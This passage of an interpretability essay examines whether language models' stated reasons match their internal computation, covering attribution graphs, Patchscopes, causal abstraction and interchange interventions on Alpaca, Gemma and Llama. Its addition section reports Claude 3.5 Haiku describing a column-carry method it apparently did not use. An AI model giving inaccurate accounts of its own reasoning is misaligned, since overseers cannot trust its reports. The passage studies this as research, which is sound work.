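The graph also contains a direct link from the "Dallas" features to features that promote "Austin", bypassing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning coexists with this shortcut. The swaps did not change the "Dallas" features, so the shortcut presumably still promoted "Austin" but was outweighed by the amplified California features. When the state features are at normal strength, the shortcut might contribute a little or a lot.

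The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and its capital is Austin" therefore describes one route correctly and omits the other. In Woodward's terms the fault is omission, which does not make the reason false. The reason would be false if the model had added, "I wouldn't have known otherwise," and the shortcut turned out to be enough to produce "Austin" without Texas. Lindsey and colleagues designed the Dallas experiments to trace how the model reached its answer, and they did not check an explanation from Haiku against the graph. They did make that comparison for an addition problem, and the explanation differed from the graph, as the discussion of addition explains.

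The Texas step also appears in models other than Haiku and in analyses that don't use transcoders. In a joint post by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, with both the Texas step and direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the same kind of question through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, without a transcoder. They found small sets of neurons that encode steps such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's output by adjusting them. Since this method uses the model's own neurons, an imperfect transcoder can't have created the step.

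Bridges also appear reliably in graphs for similar questions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested an automatic labelling method on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge and half with a country. The method found a group of features for the bridge in 97 cases, and people who checked the other three found bridge features in two.

The number of features in such a group is partly a matter of judgement. In a public Dallas graph for Gemma, a person selected 22 features and sorted them into five groups. The automatic method in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. A stated reason that mentions only Texas gives no basis for choosing between the groupings, and it can be tested with both.

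### Decoding the bridge

Bhan and colleagues did ask models for their reasons. Their classification test, described earlier, removes a concept and measures the effect on the answer. Their test for two-hop questions only looks for the concept. One of their examples is the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*, where the bridge is Ingmar Bergman and the answer is Sweden. Bhan and colleagues proceed as follows:

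1. The model answers the question, then receives the request "Give me a simple explanation of your answer."
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the bridge from the explanation.
3. A method called Patchscopes translates the first model's activations into words. It inserts an activation into a separate prompt designed to make a model describe it. Bhan and colleagues apply it at several layers, mainly at the last token of the starting item, here *Persona*.
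4. The explanation scores 1 if the stated bridge appears in at least one of the descriptions, and 0 otherwise.

The second step seems reliable. When Bhan and colleagues gave Qwen complete two-step chains, it retrieved the bridge 99.5 per cent of the time. They tested four models on questions derived from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The first column below gives each model's accuracy on the whole dataset, and the other columns cover only a sample of questions that the model answered correctly.

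| Model | Accuracy | Explanation names the correct bridge | Correct bridge decoded | Stated bridge decoded (faithfulness score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

In the last column, the stated bridge need not be correct. For the largest Gemma model, this column is 3.9 points higher than the one before it, so in at least that share of cases the explanation gave a wrong bridge that could also be decoded from the model's activations. Counting these explanations as faithful is sensible because an explanation can accurately report a mistaken step.

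The table also shows that models name the correct bridge more often than Patchscopes can find it, by 12.9 points for the largest model. Bhan and colleagues suggest that models sometimes reach the right answer without the bridge, for example by directly associating the starting item with the answer. Some explanations would then describe a step that never took place. But a decoder like Patchscopes can also miss a bridge that is there. The near-perfect results for capitals don't settle whether the bridge was absent or missed, because they come from much easier questions and a different detection method.

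For all four models, explanations named the correct bridge more often than the decoder found it, on both correct and incorrect answers. Bhan and colleagues also infer from the gap that models sometimes identify the bridge internally but fail to mention it. That may happen in individual cases, but these averages are not evidence for it.

### Present but not used

If Patchscopes finds "Texas" in the activations at "Dallas", it would probably also find it there with the prompt "The largest airport in Dallas is", because a model trained on a lot of text about Dallas will associate it with Texas whatever the question. The decoded word therefore shows that information about Texas was available, but not that the model used it to choose "Austin".

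In Gemma 2 2B, the correct bridge was decodable for 48.3 per cent of correct answers and 47.4 per cent of incorrect ones, so its presence barely predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Bhan and colleagues reasonably conclude that many failures occur in the second hop. In the 27B model, the figures were 64.9 and 46.9 per cent, which suggests a connection between representing the bridge and answering correctly but doesn't establish that the bridge caused the correct answers.

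The decoder may also add its own knowledge. If it describes an activation that represents only "Dallas" as "a city in Texas", the explanation scores 1 because the description contains "Texas". Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ask how much such descriptions tell us about the model under study. A partial check would be to count how often the decoder mentions other facts about Dallas that are irrelevant to the question. If it mentions them about as often as Texas, the appearance of "Texas" is only weak evidence that the activation represented it.

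The same problem affects attempts to improve explanations. Bhan and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, then added it to the Gemma models' activations while the models generated explanations. According to the score, this made 8.7 to 11.1 per cent of the unfaithful explanations faithful. Suppressing a direction associated with hallucination (inventing facts) did almost as well, at 8.5 to 10.0 per cent. Both interventions may just have made the models name the correct bridge more often, which would raise the score whenever that bridge was decodable, even if the models had no better access to their own reasoning.

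Swapping features, as Lindsey and colleagues did, tests whether the model uses the bridge. A researcher could take the bridge from the model's explanation, replace its representation with that of another state, and check whether the answer changes to that state's capital. To measure the shortcut, they would change "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt while holding the Texas features at their original values. If the model still answered "Austin", the bridge would have determined the answer. If it answered "Sacramento", either the shortcut would have determined the answer or the Texas features would have missed part of the bridge. The discussion of price comparison covers formal tests of this kind.

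### Comparing patching profiles

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* proposes a score called Causal Faithfulness, which compares where patching affects the answer with where it affects the explanation. Bhan and colleagues object to the score because it makes only this comparison and does not search for a particular fact.

For the Dallas question, a researcher would first change "Dallas" to another city with the same number of tokens, so that the correct answer changes. The researcher would then restore the original activations one at a time, at each layer and each token from the changed word onwards, and record in a grid how much each one raised the probability of "Austin". Repeating the procedure for the words of the explanation and averaging over them gives a second grid. The score is the cosine similarity between the two grids, so 1 means they have the same pattern.

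The researchers applied the score to six Gemma 2 models on three sets of common-sense and inference questions, none of which tested two-hop recall. Scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions generally scored higher than the versions without that training, and models that did better on the tasks also tended to score higher.

An example from the paper's appendix shows that a high score can be misleading. A model was given a sentence about two girls hanging tinsel in a room with blue curtains, and was asked whether one could infer that the curtains were red. It correctly answered no, but explained that the sentence gave information about the girls and the tree and not about the colour of the curtains. That explanation is false, since the sentence describes the curtains as blue, yet it scored 0.74, far above the average for any of the models.

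This is probably because both the answer and the explanation depended on the word "blue", which the researchers had changed to "red" for the test. Restoring the activations at that word would then affect both in similar ways. The score does not depend on what the explanation claims about the word. For the Dallas question, "Dallas is in Texas, and its capital is Austin" and "I have often seen Dallas and Austin mentioned together" describe different ways of reaching the answer, but both depend heavily on "Dallas" and might well get similar scores.

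The paper's results fit this interpretation. The researchers also calculated two narrower versions of the score, one comparing only which tokens matter and the other comparing only which layers matter. The token version was higher in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task, so answers and explanations matched more closely in which parts of the input mattered than in where the model processed them. This would happen if the answers and explanations merely shared an input, but a truthful explanation could produce the same pattern.

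A low score is also hard to interpret. An explanation contains many words, such as "is" and "the", that have little to do with the reason, and the averaging includes their patching effects. Even a truthful explanation could therefore produce a different grid from a one-word answer.

The choice of method also changes the result. An older score, CC-SHAP, makes a similar comparison but estimates each input token's importance by leaving out parts of the input in many combinations. On one common-sense task, the smallest Gemma model without instruction training scored 0.82 on CC-SHAP and −0.06 on Causal Faithfulness. The paper argues that CC-SHAP is unreliable because it feeds the model unnatural inputs. That may be right, but it doesn't show that Causal Faithfulness measures whether an explanation is true.

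Later work has extended the comparison to much larger collections of explanations. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues built a benchmark for comparing the input features that matter for an answer with those that matter for its explanation, and they note that the two often differ. They call agreement between the two self-consistency, which seems a better name than faithfulness for what these comparisons measure.

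Another option is to train models to make statements that patching can check directly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to describe the results of patching experiments, then scored the descriptions against the actual results. Each model described its own results better than the other model did, even though both were trained for the task. These descriptions are much easier to score than "Dallas is in Texas" because they are about interventions. But a correct statement that patching the activation at "Dallas" would change the answer doesn't show whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

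## Price comparison: testing a stated procedure as a causal model

A stated reason can also describe a procedure. Suppose a model is asked whether a price lies between two bounds, answers "yes", and explains, "I checked that it was above the lower bound and below the upper one." The explanation describes two checks and how to combine them. We can write these as a small algorithm and test whether the model's internal computation follows it.

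In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this kind on Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, then stated a price between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. The gap between the two amounts varied from 2.50 to 7.50 dollars, because Alpaca made too many mistakes with narrower or wider gaps. Within this range, Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues tested algorithms they had written and did not ask Alpaca for its reasons, so the explanation above is an invented example.

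### Moving one check between prices

The algorithm is a simple causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. Let A be 1 if the price is above the lower bound and 0 if it isn't. Let B be 1 if the price is below the upper bound and 0 if it isn't. The output is A AND B, so it is "yes" only when both are 1. With bounds of 3 and 8 dollars, these prices show every combination that can occur:

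| Price | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | no |

Any correct procedure gives the same outputs, so Alpaca's answers can't show whether it computes A and B. An interchange intervention can, because it makes the same change to the algorithm and to the model:

1. The researcher runs the algorithm on a base price of 2, but sets A to the value it takes for a source price of 9. A is now 1 and B is still 1, so the algorithm predicts "yes".
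2. The researcher runs Alpaca on both prices and saves the activations.
3. The researcher runs Alpaca on the base price again, replacing the part of the activation thought to represent A with the same part from the source run.
4. If Alpaca now answers "yes", the algorithm predicted the result correctly.

This pair of prices is informative because both original answers are "no". Alpaca would still output "no" if the transplanted part carried the finished answer, the price (9 is above the upper bound), or the bounds (which are the same in both prompts). Both prices are also 3.5 from the midpoint of the bounds, so if a model compared this distance with half the width of the range, swapping any of its intermediate results would leave the answer unchanged. A "yes" is therefore fairly specific evidence that the part carries A, although a swap can also push a network into a state that it never reaches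 by itself.

### Choices in translating the explanation

Turning the explanation into an algorithm requires several choices that the wording doesn't settle. One is what to answer when A and B are both 0. This never happens in ordinary use, because no price is both below 3 and above 8, but copying B's value from the 9-dollar run into the 2-dollar run creates this case. A AND B then gives "no". A rule that answers "yes" whenever A and B are equal gives "yes", though it is also right for every real price. The word "and" in the explanation favours the AND rule. If Alpaca followed the equality rule instead, the explanation could fail the test even though Alpaca classified every price correctly.

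The researcher also has to choose which values A can take. Alpaca might compute how far the price is above the lower bound but use only whether the result is positive. "I checked that it was above" would still be a fair description of that computation. An A that is only true or false would ignore the size of the margin, whereas an A that recorded the margin would make the test stricter than the explanation requires.

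The explanation concerns one price, but the test needs many, so the researcher has to decide which prices and bounds to cover and what to do about the 15 per cent of prompts that Alpaca gets wrong. Because the algorithm is always right, Alpaca's mistakes will lower the score even if Alpaca does carry out both checks. The researcher can accept the lower score, test only prompts that Alpaca answers correctly, or change the algorithm to account for the mistakes. According to Wu and colleagues, an algorithm that accounted for the mistakes could score 100 per cent on a model that often gives wrong answers.

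Some of the wording may have no counterpart in the algorithm. "I checked that it was above the lower bound and below the upper one" might suggest that Alpaca checked the lower bound first, but A AND B has no order. The explanation also doesn't identify which layer or token represents A, so the researcher has to search for it.

### When an algorithm abstracts a network

The swap is based on the assumption that a particular change to Alpaca's activations corresponds to a change in A. The theory of causal abstraction defines this correspondence. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. The network is the low-level model, *L*, whose variables include all its activation values. The algorithm is the high-level model, *H*, whose variables here are the bounds, the price, A, B and the output.

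The definition uses two functions. One, τ, translates a complete state of *L* into a state of *H*. The other, ω, translates an intervention on *L* into an intervention on *H*. *H* is an exact transformation of *L* if the following holds for every intervention *i* that ω covers:

τ(state of *L* after *i*) = state of *H* after ω(*i*)

Changing the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the change and applying it to the algorithm.

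Both functions come from an alignment map. The map sorts the variables of *L* into separate groups, one for each variable of *H*, and puts any left over into a group that matches no variable of *H*. For each variable of *H*, it includes a function that converts the values in the matching group into a value of that variable, such as A = 1. If the equation holds under these functions, *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L*, and the explanation would describe the network correctly but in less detail.

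Many different activations can count as A = 1. Geiger and colleagues connect this merging of values with proportionality and with Yablo's pigeon, which pecks at every shade of red. The merging is justified only if the rest of the network responds the same way to all the merged states. If Alpaca were more likely to output "yes" for a price far above the lower bound than for one just above it, A would be too coarse to predict its behaviour exactly.

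The definition builds on *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018). In one of its examples, two advertisements influence 99 voters in three groups. The detailed model records every vote, while the coarse one records only the total for each group and who won. Running an advertisement is the same intervention in both models. Forcing one particular voter to vote in favour has no clear counterpart in the coarse model, so an abstraction covers only some interventions.

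Beckers and Halpern also found that exact transformation is too permissive by itself. They describe two unrelated models that count as exact transformations of each other because the only intervention allowed is to change nothing. They therefore require τ to reach every high-level state, and they derive ω from τ instead of letting the researcher choose it separately. So once researchers studying Alpaca have said which part of an activation represents A, they can't reinterpret a failed swap as a change to some other variable.

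Constructive abstraction also requires a separate group for each variable. Beckers and Halpern defined a broader relation, strong abstraction, without this requirement, and conjectured that under minor conditions every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not. So the algorithm might still describe Alpaca correctly in this broader sense even if researchers could not find separate parts of the activations for A and B.

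### Learning where A is

It is unlikely that any single neuron in Alpaca represents A. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network that computes the AND of two inputs, which can stand for A and B. Two neurons hold both values, but in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

- neuron 1 = 0.94 × A + 0.34 × B
- neuron 2 = −0.34 × A + 0.94 × B

The network's last step undoes the tilt to recover A and B, adds them, and answers "yes" if the total is 2. The two neurons have values 0.34 and 0.94 for the base price (A = 0, B = 1), and 0.94 and −0.34 for the source price (A = 1, B = 0).

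If a researcher swaps only neuron 1, the pair becomes 0.94 and 0.94. The network recovers A = 0.56 and B = 1.20 from these values. They add up to 1.77, so it still answers "no". The swap fails even though the network uses A. If the researcher rotates the activations by 20 degrees to undo the tilt, then swaps A and rotates back, the neurons become 1.28 and 0.60. The network recovers A = 1 and B = 1 and answers "yes".

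Distributed alignment search, which Tigges and colleagues also used to find a sentiment direction, learns such a rotation when nobody knows the angle. At each token and layer, Alpaca's activation has 4,096 numbers, so the rotation is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. The search works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and a token, and draws pairs of base and source prompts. The algorithm supplies the predicted answer for each swap.
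2. Alpaca processes both prompts, and the current rotation converts the two activations into new coordinates.
3. The method copies some of the source's coordinates into the base activation, rotates the result back, and lets Alpaca finish its answer.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the predicted answer more probable. Alpaca's own weights stay fixed throughout.
5. After many repetitions, the researcher tests the finished rotation on new pairs.

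In the original method, the researcher must choose how many coordinates to swap. Wu and colleagues introduced a version that also learns this number. At first it swaps only a fraction of each coordinate, and these fractions move towards 0 or 1 as training continues. In the final test, each coordinate is either fully swapped or left alone. When training succeeded, each variable needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the coordinates.

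A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it adds no information to the activation. It is also reversible, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an abstraction carries over when someone rewrites the low-level model in this way. As with the sentiment direction, the risk comes from the search, which keeps whichever rotation best produces the predicted answers.

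The result is also only what *PLOT* (2026) calls a handle, not a full alignment map. It specifies how to intervene but not which value of A a given activation represents. Geiger and colleagues give each activation the value that the algorithm computes for the same prompt. This would be impossible if two prompts with different values of A produced identical activations in the part assigned to A, and the proposed abstraction would then be wrong.

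### Four procedures with the same answers

The equation for exact transformation either holds or fails, and in a large network it will almost always fail somewhere. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

accuracy = swaps with the predicted answer ÷ all swaps tested

If the base and source are always the same prompt, the swaps change nothing and the measure becomes ordinary accuracy on the task. All four algorithms that Wu and colleagues tested solve the price task perfectly, so by that measure they would tie. They differ in the intermediate results they compute:

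| Procedure | Variable swapped | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower bound, then combine the result with the upper bound | A | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Check both bounds, then combine the results | A or B | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Compare the distance from the midpoint with half the width of the range | midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Treat the two bounds as a single range | range | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

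"Best" means the highest score at any of the tokens and layers searched. Wu and colleagues ran each search three times and kept the best run, so the figures for all four procedures are biased upwards.

The procedure in the invented explanation scored 0.86. A much higher score was unlikely because the procedure never makes a mistake and Alpaca is right 85 per cent of the time. On prompts that Alpaca answered correctly, the score was 0.88. On a scale where the random-rotation score is 0 and Alpaca's task accuracy is 1, checking both bounds scores slightly above 1, the midpoint procedure about 0.4 and the single-range procedure about 0.5.

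The single-check algorithm, which has a variable for the lower-bound check but none for the upper, scored highest. This doesn't make it a better description, because it specifies less of the computation, and it is compatible with the explanation. The 0.86 combines swaps of A with swaps of B, so it doesn't show how well each half of the explanation scored. To score each clause of the explanation, a researcher would need to report the two separately.

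The low scores for the midpoint and the range are weaker evidence against Alpaca computing them than they look. Wu and colleagues searched from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, plus one earlier token as a control. The bounds come before the price, so Alpaca could have computed the midpoint or the range there and retrieved it later through attention, and swaps at later tokens might then have missed it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a variable doesn't prove it is absent.

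### Controls in the Alpaca study

A search this flexible could succeed by chance, so Wu and colleagues ran several controls. At one token after the price, in layer 10, the procedure that checks both bounds scored 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one. The learned rotation therefore isolated information that an arbitrary set of coordinates does not.

They also ran the search on the first layer of an untrained network with random weights, which got almost none of the original prompts right. The search still reached 0.69 at some tokens, slightly above the 0.66 from always giving the most frequent answer. It could also find coordinates that made the network output "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But these rotations scored 0 when the researchers changed the prompts. A moderate score on the original kind of prompt is therefore very weak evidence, and success on new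 kinds of prompt matters much more.

Alpaca's rotations worked on new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation for A on prompts with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, where it scored 0.94. When they changed the bounds to 2.51 and 5.51 dollars without retraining, it scored 0.95. A direction that only separated prices above and below 5.49 should have scored much lower with the new bounds. The direction the rotation found therefore seems to represent where the price lies relative to the current lower bound, as the explanation would require.

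The procedure that checks both bounds scored 0.83 when an irrelevant sentence such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams" came before the instructions. It also scored 0.83 when Alpaca had to say "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", which suggests that the rotation captures something more general than a tendency to say "yes".

Wu and colleagues also suggest, less convincingly, that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it makes a mistake. On prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly, swaps produced the predicted answer 71 per cent of the time, which they compare with Alpaca's accuracy of 0 on the same prompts. But there are only two possible answers. When a swap is supposed to reverse the correct answer, the predicted answer is the wrong one Alpaca already gave, so Alpaca will match the prediction even if the swap does nothing. If about half of the swaps are meant to reverse the answer, as the random-rotation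 scores suggest, the relevant baseline is about 50 per cent. The result is still above this baseline, but by about 21 points rather than 71.

Another control would be to train a rotation on pairs with scrambled predicted answers. This is a stricter test than a comparison with random directions, which haven't been trained to change the output. For example, Eftekharizadeh's cue direction outperformed a random direction with similar geometry, and only the comparison with scrambled labels cast doubt on it.

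### Reading a partial score

The idea of grading an abstraction goes back to *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019). In Geiger and colleagues' version, a researcher has to choose how to measure the difference between the two models' states, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy counts a matching output as 1 and anything else as 0, then takes the average. The 2019 paper used the largest difference instead, so when answers are yes or no, a single failed swap would give an algorithm the worst possible score.

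The choice of interventions can matter as much as the model. Suppose the bounds are 3 and 8, base and source prices are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a network classifies every price correctly. If an attempted swap of A does nothing, the network still gives the predicted answer for 64 per cent of pairs, because most swaps of A aren't supposed to change the answer. If the swap instead copies the source's finished answer, the network gives the predicted answer for 74 per cent. Only the remaining 26 per cent of pairs can distinguish A from the finished answer. The swap from 9 dollars to 2 is one of them, and testing more pairs like it would make the score more informative.

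This may help explain the 0.70 and 0.72 for the other procedures. Alpaca has presumably computed its answer by the time it nears the end of the prompt, so a rotation that copies part of that answer could score higher than a random one without finding a midpoint or a range. The scores don't measure what share of a description is true.

An intermediate score might also come from a description that is nearly perfect for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for such a split in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answer, then search for a group in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to recognize new inputs that belong to the group, and examine what the group's members have in common.

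They tried this on a version of GPT-2 trained to compute (P AND Q) OR R. One location appeared to represent the final answer, with a score of 0.78. But swaps there worked mainly when P AND Q was false, which makes the answer the same as R, so the location could have been representing R alone. The same analysis of Alpaca might show that swaps of A fail mostly for prices within a few cents of the lower bound. The explanation would then be accurate for most prices, and the researcher could say which ones.

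*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and assigns different algorithms to different inputs. It can leave some inputs without an algorithm, so it reports both how faithful the combined description is and how many inputs it explains. Both are needed because faithfulness alone is easy to achieve. An algorithm with no intermediate variables can't be wrong about the network's internal steps because it doesn't describe any. At the other extreme, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself. When a model explains a correct answer, a high score is stronger evidence for "I checked both bounds" than for "I gave the right answer" because the first explanation can fail in more ways.

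### Swaps that work through an unused direction

A high score also depends on how flexible the alignment map is. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm, a result covered in the discussion of small logic networks. Wu and colleagues allowed only rotations. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the map in advance, so a good score can't come from fitting the map to the desired answers.

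Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that even quite simple maps can mislead. They invented a grammatical rule that no competent model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They then searched Pythia-1b for a variable that carried out this rule and found one. Swapping it between sentences about men and women made the model favour "is" or "are" as the rule predicts.

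Pythia-1b doesn't choose between "is" and "are" by gender. It has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes plural verbs more likely. The learned map combined the two, so that a difference in gender pushed the activation towards a plural verb. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect but worked less consistently, although Sutter and colleagues prove that they can create parasite features under stricter conditions. (The discussion of choosing a name covers a related dispute about patching parts of activations.)

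The price task is open to the same problem. A price below the lower bound is also below the upper bound, so whenever a swap changes A, the predicted answer is "yes" if the new value is 1 and "no" if it is 0. Suppose Alpaca had one direction that separated prices above and below the current lower bound, and an unrelated direction that made "yes" more likely. A map that combined them could produce the predicted answer on every swap of A, including the one from 9 dollars to 2. The success with new bounds is good evidence that Alpaca represents A, but it doesn't show that Alpaca normally uses A to decide.

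Removing the coordinates that the search found is one way to check whether the model uses them. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found two dimensions that could control the result of two-digit addition as if they represented a carried one. But removing those dimensions reduced accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. Sutter and colleagues call this strong evidence that the model didn't use the two dimensions, though not proof, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

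A researcher could remove the coordinates in Alpaca that align with A, then test prices below the lower bound, where the correct answer depends on A. If Alpaca still rejected those prices as reliably as before, the stated reason "I checked that it was above the lower bound" would be in doubt, despite the score of 0.90 for swapping A.

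## Addition: saying "carry the one" after computing another way

In the price example, people supplied both the explanation and the algorithm, whereas Lindsey and colleagues compared a model's own explanation with its computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, Haiku described the method taught in schools. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The arithmetic is correct, and the explanation includes an intermediate value, the carried 1, that researchers can look for inside a model.

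The attribution graph for this sum shows that Haiku instead estimates the size of the answer, separately finds its last digit, and combines the two.

### Two paths to 95

To see what each feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 addition problems that pair two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted the results on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature that tracks the size of the sum produces a diagonal band, while one that tracks last digits produces a regular lattice of dots.

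In the size path for 36+59, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for "the sum is near 92". In the other path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the feature for the pair of endings a lookup-table feature because it works like an entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums. Together, the two results identify 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

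Anthropic's researchers tested the paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activity. Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the two numbers weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. The paths therefore seem to be largely independent. The wrong answers are harder to interpret. Haiku might have reached 98 by using 9+9 for the last digit, but by the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, from 6+6, and it gave 91.

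Haiku also uses the lookup feature in text without a plus sign, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 was published in 1959+36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

These experiments are good evidence for the two paths, but they can't rule out a carry. Both 6+9 and 9+9 produce one, so the school method would also give 98 after the swap. Swapping in the feature for 1+2, which produces no carry, would be more informative. Haiku would output 83 if the carry came from the last digits, or 93 if it combined the new last digit with a separate estimate of the sum's size.

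### Is the explanation false?

Lindsey and colleagues checked whether Haiku used the school method in the conversation and the two paths only for the bare sum. They computed a graph for the conversation itself, tracing back from "95", and found the same features as for the bare sum. They conclude that Haiku has no insight into how it adds. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add through a different process.

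The question was how Haiku had got its answer, and Haiku replied in the first person and the past tense, so most users would take the reply as a report of its own computation. If the question had been how to add 36 and 59, the reply could fairly be read as describing a standard method, with no claim about what Haiku itself had done. Someone who works out 36+59 as 36+60−1 might still show a child the column method. A researcher could ask a model both for the method it would teach and for the method it used. If it always gave the same answer to both, its answer to the second question would be very weak evidence about how it adds.

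Another reply is that the explanation is true at a coarser level. In 36 + 59, the tens digit of the answer is 9 and not 8 because 6 and 9 add up to more than 9. With 53 in place of 59, the answer is 89. But this is a fact about addition. If "I carried the 1" means no more than this, it is true of any model that adds correctly, and we can't learn from it how Haiku does the addition.

"Carry the one" is informative only if it means that some part of Haiku's computation registers whether the last digits add up to more than 9 and changes the tens digit when they do. That part could be spread over many neurons and several layers and still count as a carry.

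The rest of the explanation doesn't depend on this. "I added the ones" is roughly right because Haiku did look up the pair 6 and 9, but the feature it used represents a sum ending in 5, not the number 15. "I added the tens" has less support because the size path uses approximate values of 36 and 59, not the digits 3 and 5.

### Searching for the carried 1

An interchange intervention can test whether a model uses a carry. A researcher would run the model on 36+59, replace whatever represents the carry with its value from a sum that has no carry, such as 31+52, and see whether the answer changes from 95 to 85. Lindsey and colleagues did not report this swap for Haiku, but other researchers have run versions of it on models whose weights are public.

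*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the test for two-digit sums. In its example, the base sum is 17+25 and the source is 30+47. Without the carry, 42 should become 32. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer at the best layer, for four ways of locating the carry:

| Where the method looked for the carry | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
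| Directions learned by distributed alignment search | 35% | 65% |
| Individual dimensions of the activation | 43% | 58% |
| Principal components (the directions of greatest variation) | 44% | 56% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder (a learned dictionary of features) | 44% | 55% |

Distributed alignment search scored much higher on multiple-choice science questions, where the variable was the position of the correct option. It scored 88 per cent in Gemma and 84 per cent in Llama, so the low scores for the carry don't come from a general weakness of the method.

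Sutter and colleagues got the swap to work in Llama 3.1 8B, using the two dimensions mentioned earlier that the model hardly needed for addition. Swapping in the carry value from 18+11, which is zero, should change the model's answer to 27+64 from 91 to 81. When they moved activations within those two dimensions, they found one direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction along which the answer rose or fell by 10. The map used for the swap had linked the two directions. Similar maps could use the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no method of carrying would do. Llama therefore seems to register whether a sum has a carry, but the successful swap doesn't show that it uses this signal to add.

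Longer sums give a similar result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied Olmo 3 7B at successive stages of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Simple classifiers could read the carries from the model's activations. Dalton chose 64 pairs of problems in which reversing the carry into one column should change only that digit of the answer. Interventions using distributed alignment search produced the complete predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of pairs at the earliest stage and 12.5 per cent in the final model. Patching whole activations at the eight tokens before the model worked out the column never produced it. Dalton cautions that the carry may be elsewhere, or in a form these methods can't isolate.

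The test does find a carry in some models. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that, in small transformers trained on arithmetic, swapping only the carry that decided a digit changed exactly that digit, while control swaps did not. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) finds an explicit carry in a small model trained on multiplication, and suggests that large models lack one because their training data never required systematic carrying. Since interventions can find a carry in models that have one, failing to find one in larger models is stronger evidence that they lack it.

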